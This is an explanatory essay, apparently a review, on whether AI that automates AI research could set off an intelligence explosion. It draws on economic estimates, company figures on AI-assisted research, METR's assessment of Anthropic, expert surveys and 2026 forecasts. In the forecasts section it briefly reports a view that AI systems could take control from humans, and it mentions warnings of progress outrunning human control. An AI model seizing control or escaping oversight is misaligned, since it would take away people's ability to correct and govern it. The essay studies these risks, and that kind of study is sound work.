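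The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. Also, making people more productive does not increase research by the same factor if experiments still need as much compute. If labour accounts for a third of research, quadrupling labour raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

But the gain per point may have risen over time, which an average doesn't show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

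The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on r. With Ho and Whitfill's highest value of 1.9, it falls from 15% to 8%, and 9% would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an estimate that overall efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. With the same growth in effort, r would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%. But companies have begun to use far more compute to run AI agents for research, which makes research effort grow faster. Unless efficiency also grows faster, r is lower and the threshold higher. The calibration suggests that the loop was not sustaining itself up to mid-2026, but it is weak evidence about 2027 because both numbers are so uncertain.

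### Advances that need scale

All of these estimates come from years when compute grew rapidly. If some of the progress that researchers credit to better software depended on more compute, r would be lower once compute stopped growing.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer is thus a much greater improvement for large models than for small ones. Not every advance works this way, since the choice between two common training methods made about the same difference at every scale they tested.

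According to Cunningham and colleagues, this research suggests that the efficiency of pretraining has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Replacing threefold with 1.5-fold in the calculation with OpenAI's inputs lowers r from 0.96 to about 0.35. This is pessimistic, because a company whose compute stopped growing would still have an enormous amount of it. But the dependence on scale clearly lowers r, and it also weakens the calibration, which assumes that better algorithms and more compute affect capability equally.

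Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which each new algorithm works only once there is enough compute to use it. Automated researchers could then invent excellent algorithms but have to wait for chips before they could use them.

This problem may be smaller than it appears from history, however. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that worked well at large scale. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for other methods, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

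Chan and colleagues also list reasons why r could be higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out progress after pretraining, such as further training and better tools for AI agents. They may also understate the value of gains in capability, if no number of weaker systems can replace a stronger one. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them, whereas Gundlach and colleagues have measured the dependence on scale. That is a reason to treat r values of 1.2 to 1.9 as optimistic for an explosion on existing chips.

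### Data and time

Better algorithms are of limited use without data to learn from. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly avoided this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from their successes. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can often test a change and see whether it helps. It is less suited to biology, where a test may be a slow experiment on living cells. So a shortage of data seems more likely to hold back AI's broader abilities than its ability to do AI research.

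Time could be a more serious limit. Long training runs take three months or more, but in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling of software quality takes only about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. Most progress on that timetable would have to come from changes that don't need a long training run, such as improving an existing model or making it cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues think this could help but don't know how much.

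Extra researchers can't remove the delay, because of the limits on parallel work that Trammell describes. A company also can't avoid it by trying every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) combinations. Trammell thinks that in the past, research usually ran short of researchers before it ran short of ways to divide up the work. If so, we can learn little from past growth rates about what would happen if a company suddenly had a million AI researchers.

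Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. If this pattern is general, running more copies of today's agents would soon stop helping, though better agents might find improvements that these missed. The agent's results are preliminary because they came from a single run.

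Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of historical data would add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. Another is to test how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A full test at the largest scale would cost as much as training a frontier model, which only a few companies can afford. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

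## Measurements of AI research inside the leading companies

Past growth rates come from years when people did nearly all AI research, so they are a poor guide to what happens once AI does much of it. In 2026 the leading companies published figures on how much of their research AI now does, and an outside group studied one of the companies closely. Most of the figures measure how much work AI does or how often it succeeds, and few measure whether AI is improving faster as a result.

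### Code and research work at Anthropic

AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. But this share doesn't show how much total output grew. Suppose staff wrote 100 lines a day before using AI. If they still write 100 and AI adds 400, AI's share is 80% and output has grown fivefold. If they now write 20 and AI writes the other 80, the share is the same but output has not grown.

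Anthropic's other figure, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. This rise could have only a modest effect on research speed. If the 26% is a share of the time the work would have taken people, and AI did that part instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger because AI also helps people with the other 74%, or smaller if AI mostly took over easy work that never delayed the research.

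### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI measured how much its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, and published the results in September in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June they had worked less in total than the staff. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

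Researchers who ran experiments also ran more of them in August than in any month since January 2025, when OpenAI began counting. But the company had far more compute by then, so agents don't explain the whole increase. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

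In August, new security restrictions cut the computing power used for one kind of training experiment on OpenAI's most advanced models by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers apparently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, which suggests that compute already limits research at OpenAI. This evidence covers only one week at one company, but Whitfill and Wu had no direct evidence of this kind.

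In November OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with newer figures on how often agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Tasks that researchers gave to agents | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

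Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reported that they completed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs without human help, but only 25% of the work of writing the software that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company's view that "humans are still central to AI development". Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

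The success rates are estimates. OpenAI explained in the September report that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that the company left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, so the rates don't come from a fixed test. If researchers learned which tasks suit agents, part of the improvement reflects better delegation rather than better AI. If they instead began delegating more ambitious tasks, the figures understate how much the agents improved.

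### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google says its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all coding, technical design and generation of research ideas. Yet in October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and investment.

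In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. AI may do much of the work behind each advance while mostly replacing human effort instead of adding to it. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster, if each release is a smaller step. The October statement is the stronger evidence about pace, because the company based it on an index it tracks over time.

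### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its AI models.

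METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models, including ones it has not released. The result depends on how one analyses the scores:

| Method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
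|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 is too low.

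The words "well-specified" are an important restriction. AP (2026) left it out, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work.

There is some evidence that it applies poorly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on test results with the tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the forecasts implied tasks 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which suggests that progress on real research work has been slower than progress on tests. A constant gap would have been compatible with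 METR's finding, since a test can overstate how good AI is and still track how fast it improves.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it disclosed how far they depended on the missing material. It also wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take on trust METR's finding that no clear bottleneck stands in the way of further acceleration.

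### More code, faster tasks and faster progress

AI can produce several times as much code without making research several times as fast, and research can speed up several times without doubling the pace of AI progress.

Suppose a project takes ten days, five for writing code and five for choosing what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding instant, the project still takes five days, so a team can finish at most twice as many projects and write at most twice as much useful code. Thomas Kwa of METR used this kind of reasoning to work out what Anthropic's rising code output implies about the speed of its research. If the team's code output more than doubles, either AI has sped up the other work too, or people are writing code they would not have bothered with before. One reader of Kwa's analysis described the second possibility, saying their team could test more product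 ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

Task speedups can be misleading in the same way. A researcher who used to make two charts a day and now makes twenty is ten times faster at making charts. But most of the extra charts would probably not have been worth an hour each, so the research is not ten times faster.

Even faster research speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's doubling to see how much faster the researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. With round numbers, the calculation goes like this:

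1. Before the acceleration, growing compute and better algorithms each contributed half of all progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and there is no extra compute for experiments, tripling the output takes nine times as much research labour.
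3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that by now it must be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match with the calculation. The match is weaker than it looks, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and the calculation's equal weights are only an assumption. But the calculation shows why a twofold gain in overall progress would be a large effect, while a tenfold gain in some measure of activity may not be.

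### Did AI cause the doubling?

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. By the calculation above, this would require researchers to be about six times as productive, not nine.

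The material that Anthropic removed includes the reasons for METR's 80%. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began to train models to reason at length before answering. Agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

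Epoch AI's data support the first half of this account. The best score on its index rose by 6 points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 14 points a year afterwards. So a new training method can more than double the pace without any help from AI systems that do research. This does not show that the same happened at Anthropic, and METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not see. Still, both accounts predict a doubling at Anthropic, so the doubling is not evidence for one over the other.

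If AI assistance is the cause, OpenAI and Google, whose researchers also use agents heavily, should see a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models. Google's steady trend up to October is slight evidence against this explanation, unless Anthropic's agents are much better or its staff use them more effectively.

The shape of the acceleration is also somewhat uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. The scores also fit quite well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had ruled out a jump with no change of pace, but a jump followed by a smaller change of pace would leave less for AI assistance to explain.

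### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from other inputs such as compute.

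In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version stated this with less confidence, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

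In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had done so. Anthropic said it based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Because the announcement is partly a forecast, it shows that Anthropic takes further acceleration seriously but adds little to METR's evidence that acceleration has already happened.

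### Why a doubling is not yet an explosion

At twice the earlier pace, two years of progress take one year. That is well short of an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, in which years of progress take months or less. The pace would have to keep rising to reach that point.

Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since then. The table shows two ways this could continue.

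| Year to October | Pace stays doubled | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 points | 15 points |
| 2026 | 29 points | 29 points |
| 2027 | 29 points | 58 points |
| 2028 | 29 points | 116 points |

The middle column still represents rapid progress. In the past, each doubling of training compute has added a roughly constant number of points to the index, so a steady rise corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. The growth rate is higher than before, but it stays constant. Similarly, after reasoning models arrived, the pace of progress at the frontier more than doubled once and then held steady.

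If AI stopped getting better at research, progress would slow towards its old rate as ideas got harder to find. A pace that stayed doubled for years would therefore be a sign that AI's contribution was still growing, though not by enough to make progress accelerate.

One more year of scores should distinguish 29 points from 58, since Epoch AI's margin of error is only a few points. The tests themselves may be a bigger problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, released on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that the abilities AI needs for research are becoming harder to measure.

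AI companies keep adding staff and chips, so even a pace of progress that doubled every year would not prove that AI was sustaining its own acceleration. To separate the causes, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Economists could then measure how much research productivity rises per index point for each new model, instead of relying on a rough estimate of 9%, which is below the 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If the gain per point stayed below the threshold while the index rose faster, the extra speed would be coming from outside inputs such as new staff and chips. Progress should keep accelerating even at a company that stopped adding them if the gain rose above the threshold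 and stayed there.

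## What experts expect

Measurements cover only past progress, and models give conflicting predictions, so many people ask AI researchers for a forecast. Most published forecasts, like Kurzweil's for 2029, are about when machines will match humans. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion must also say what happens next, and an expert can have little idea of that even when fairly sure of the date machines will match humans.

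### The surveys by Grace and colleagues

Since 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI venues, asking nearly the same questions each time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the third and compares it with the others.

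| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2 conferences |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2 conferences |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5 conferences and a journal |

Grace led a fourth wave of the survey in 2024 and promised the results "soon" in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, but the latest published answers are from October 2023. They predate reasoning models and today's AI agents.

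For the questions about an intelligence explosion, respondents had to suppose that *high-level machine intelligence* already exists, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then read an argument. If AI systems do "nearly all research and development", better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. The resulting feedback loop, according to the argument, "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". Two further questions asked how likely certain changes were within two years and within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. These are the median answers:

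| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Global technological progress is dramatically faster after 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same after 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions after 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same after 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The median respondent thus considered a very fast explosion unlikely but plausible, and a slower one more likely than not. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom found something similar in their 2012–2013 survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, in which experts expected superintelligence within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence.

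The argument's claim is strong because it covers all technology. AI progress could become ten times faster, enough to meet Chan and colleagues' definition, while medicine and construction advanced far more slowly. But the claim is only that the loop "could" have this effect, so a respondent could accept it without expecting an explosion. Respondents also read a case for an explosion but none against it.

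Oddly, these medians hardly moved in seven years. Between 2022 and 2023 the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, yet expectations about the aftermath stayed the same. Perhaps researchers learned a lot from the progress of 2023 about when such machines would arrive, but nothing about what they would do next. More likely, many people chose a round number on a subject they had rarely considered. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

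Another part of the survey gives some evidence against an intelligence explosion on existing chips. Respondents estimated how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. They thought that halving the fall in the price of computing would have reduced progress the most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms the least. If they are right, adding many automated researchers would help less than the simplest models suggest. But opinions varied widely, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because so many answered 0% or 100%.

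### How wording moves the date

To estimate when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a smooth curve to them and averaged everyone's curves. The averaged curve for 2023 gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Small changes in the question made a large difference:

| What the 2023 survey asked | Date with a 50% chance |
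|---|---|
| In how many years will machines that can do every task have a given probability? | 2040 |
| How probable are such machines within a given number of years? | 2057 |
| Both versions combined | 2047 |
| When will machines be able to do every occupation? | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues can't explain the 69-year gap between the two forecasts. Respondents may have become more cautious because they first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The date of 2047 is a rough summary of opinion, and a slightly different survey would have produced another.

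Selection seems to be a smaller problem. Most people who were invited didn't answer, but the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and offered $50, so it gave people who worry about AI no special reason to reply. AI Impacts found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond. Those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years sooner than other respondents, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. But people who expect little from AI rarely make a career of it, and no invitation can remove that bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent optimists about the field for this kind of reason.

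### Interviews at companies and universities

Surveys collect many numerical answers but little of the reasoning behind them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The other five came from elsewhere in industry or nonprofits.

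The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI that develops better AI, "faster and better than the last time", until the process no longer needs people. They called the result exponential growth, but if each round of development were both shorter and more productive than the last, growth would be super-exponential.

Seventeen participants expected AI to move gradually from helping with code to doing AI research by itself. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Explosive growth was more controversial, and sixteen interviews included technical reasons to doubt it. Eleven participants mentioned limited compute and five mentioned limited data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to struggle more with the ideas. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad, since AI can already produce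 many ideas.

Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. All the company researchers said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged it. Academics had often given it little thought, and one said anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

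Company researchers may know better, since they see unreleased models and have watched earlier objections fail. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and sceptics among the participants pointed out that the companies have investors to impress. Academics have incentives too, because their culture rewards criticism. Each of these explanations would produce the same split, so the split doesn't show which group is right.

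We can't infer much about the wider field from these numbers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found ten of the participants through professional contacts and recommendations, and seven through their writing on subjects such as self-improving AI. Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but that doesn't show they thought the risk was likely.

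The interviews are more useful for the evidence that participants said would change their minds. One suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. About a year later, Anthropic's staff informally estimated that they had passed that level. Another participant would count how many times the length of tasks AI can complete must double to reach 40 hours.

### Forecasts from 2026

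Several prominent people now expect some form of human-level AI within a few years, but they have different kinds of machine in mind. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026) reports a forecast by Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and others. Digg reports Legg's forecast in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) contains another forecast.

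| Forecaster | Month | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Even odds by mid-2028 |
| Hassabis | October | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg | November | AI can do the mental tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
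| Mowshowitz | November | AI can take over AI research | Somewhat below 50% by the end of 2027 |

Hassabis sets a far higher standard than Legg. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost no human could pass that test. Kokotajlo's milestone is narrower than either standard, because AI could replace every programmer at a company and still be poor at other work.

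None of the four milestones is an intelligence explosion. Legg thinks human-level AI has good odds of arriving within about a year, but the Google DeepMind report he co-wrote leaves open whether self-improvement would lead to an explosion or fade out. By contrast, Mowshowitz expects AI that can take over AI research to lead quickly to AI that surpasses people at everything. According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, and thinks AI systems could take control from humans within six to twelve months.

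These forecasts are not independent. Many people shortened theirs in November after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz thought the report should not have surprised anyone who had paid attention to what the companies were saying. If a dozen forecasters react to the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. The dates also change quickly. Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

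### Commercial interest

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting to expect rapid change. In his newsletter, *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", because AI has begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes without human help. This work is evidence that AI is capable, but not that it is speeding up its own development, so Clark seems to use "singularity" in its loose sense. He openly acknowledges that he both reports on AI progress and contributes to it. Within weeks of the speech, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and investors will pay more for an AI company if they expect its products to transform the world.

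Commercial interest doesn't explain everything, however. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support developing tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Many of the signatories would probably lose money if governments used such tools. The statement warns of a "real risk" that AI progress accelerates beyond human control, but says the size of the acceleration is hard to predict. We can't tell from the signatures how many employees read the statement and disagreed.

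Researchers more generally may have become more worried too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents preferred slower progress, though the two surveys may not be comparable. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion only a small chance can still want a slowdown if they think the harm would be great enough.

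### Checking the forecasts

Some forecasts from the 2023 survey can already be compared with events. Respondents gave even odds that AI would be able to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22 years. They expected it to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Three years after the survey, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a month later the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI. Even in 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts in another survey gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

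The 2023 respondents also named occupations they thought would be among the last for machines to take over. They most often chose computer and mathematical work, where AI has since advanced fastest. They may have understood the difficulties of their own field better than those of other people's jobs.

But experts haven't always been too cautious. Later waves repeated 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, and respondents moved 15 of them to later dates. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. The 2023 result of 24 years fits this pattern suspiciously well, but the 2016 result of 45 years and the much shorter forecasts of 2026 do not.

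Nobody can check forecasts of the aftermath in this way, because no past case exists. A researcher who correctly predicted AI's progress in mathematics has shown some understanding of current methods, but no skill at predicting what millions of automated researchers would do. The surveys don't establish how likely an intelligence explosion is, but they do show that more than a fringe takes the idea seriously, since the median AI researcher has given the argument roughly even odds since 2016.

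More specific questions could help. In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. If one of those conditions comes about, researchers can check the predictions against what follows. That would test forecasts of the first stages of an acceleration, but not of how far it would go.

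## Whether the question belongs to philosophy

AI researchers answered the surveys described above, and economists made most of the estimates of research returns. Philosophers wrote several of the best-known arguments about a singularity, but what they can add to a forecast is less obvious. This is partly because the subject involves three tasks: predicting whether a singularity will happen, asking what would follow if it did, and working out what terms such as "intelligence" mean, as Hutter tried to do.

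In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom replied to critics of three of his claims: that machines have a substantial chance of outsmarting humans within 50 years, that this would have immense consequences, and that people should therefore give it serious attention. One critic, Ellen Jenkins, agreed that the subject deserved attention but had objections to his case.

### How the subject reached philosophers

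In 2010 Chalmers wrote that academics had mostly ignored the singularity. Few had appreciated Good's article when it came out, and later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute. Chalmers suspected that the idea seemed too speculative for academics. One exception was Douglas Hofstadter, who organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Chalmers had been a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI lab.

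*Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer 2016) gives a similar explanation for the silence of AI researchers. Conitzer, then a computer scientist at Duke University, recalled that the field had promised too much in its early decades and lost funding when it failed to deliver. Researchers then worked hard to win respect as scientists and learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. When Bostrom spoke at a large AI conference in Phoenix in 2016, some of them complained that the invitation gave him credibility he didn't deserve. *Prospect* published a version of the essay as "Artificial intelligence: where's the philosophical scrutiny?", though most of it is about why Conitzer's own colleagues avoid philosophical questions. Both explanations are about reputation, so neither is a reason to think the question is a bad one.

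Chalmers thought the neglect was a shame, for practical and philosophical reasons. An intelligence explosion might lead to a cure for every known disease or to the end of the human race, so even a small chance of one deserves thought. It also raises old questions about intelligence, value, consciousness and personal identity. He argued that the practical questions depend on the philosophical ones. For example, to judge whether an explosion would be good, we need a view of how intelligence relates to value.

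The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium on his paper began at a party. Awret, who edited the first of its two issues, recalls that he and Chalmers agreed on the idea at the end of a 2010 conference on consciousness in Tucson. In his reply, Chalmers sorted the 26 commentaries by attitude, and he also listed which contributors were academic philosophers. Combining the two lists gives this table:

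| Attitude to a singularity | Commentaries | Philosophers among their authors |
|---|---|---|
| Wholehearted support | 4 | 0 |
| Sympathy | 11 | 5 |
| Mild scepticism | 3 | 2 |
| Wholehearted scepticism | 7 | 1 |
| Not classified | 1 | 1 |

These people chose to write about the subject, so we can't infer much from the table about philosophers in general. Of the nine philosophers, only Bostrom, Bringsjord and Jesse Prinz dealt mainly with whether a singularity or human-level AI will occur. The others wrote about consciousness, personal identity or theology. Daniel Dennett, for instance, spent most of his commentary on Chalmers's view of consciousness.

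Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it, so the symposium tested the forecast less than its size suggests. Philosophers have since tested it further, above all in the dispute between Thorstad and the defenders of the singularity hypothesis. They also debate the consequences of advanced AI in their journals. In December 2025, for example, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied to a set of critics in *AI Survival Stories*.

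### Is it a question for engineers and economists?

The simplest reason for philosophers to leave the question alone is that answering it requires a forecast, and nobody can work out the returns to AI research by reflection. Conitzer reports that at the Phoenix conference, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni got a laugh by remarking that Bostrom's talk contained no data, though he quickly added that this was inherent in the problem. Another researcher, Tom Dietterich, doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion and asked what experiments could test the idea.

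This was a fair question, and it now has some answers. One is Trammell's proposed experiment, which would give the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents. Another is METR's data on Anthropic, the kind of evidence that Bostrom lacked. Where such measurements exist, philosophers have no special authority over them.

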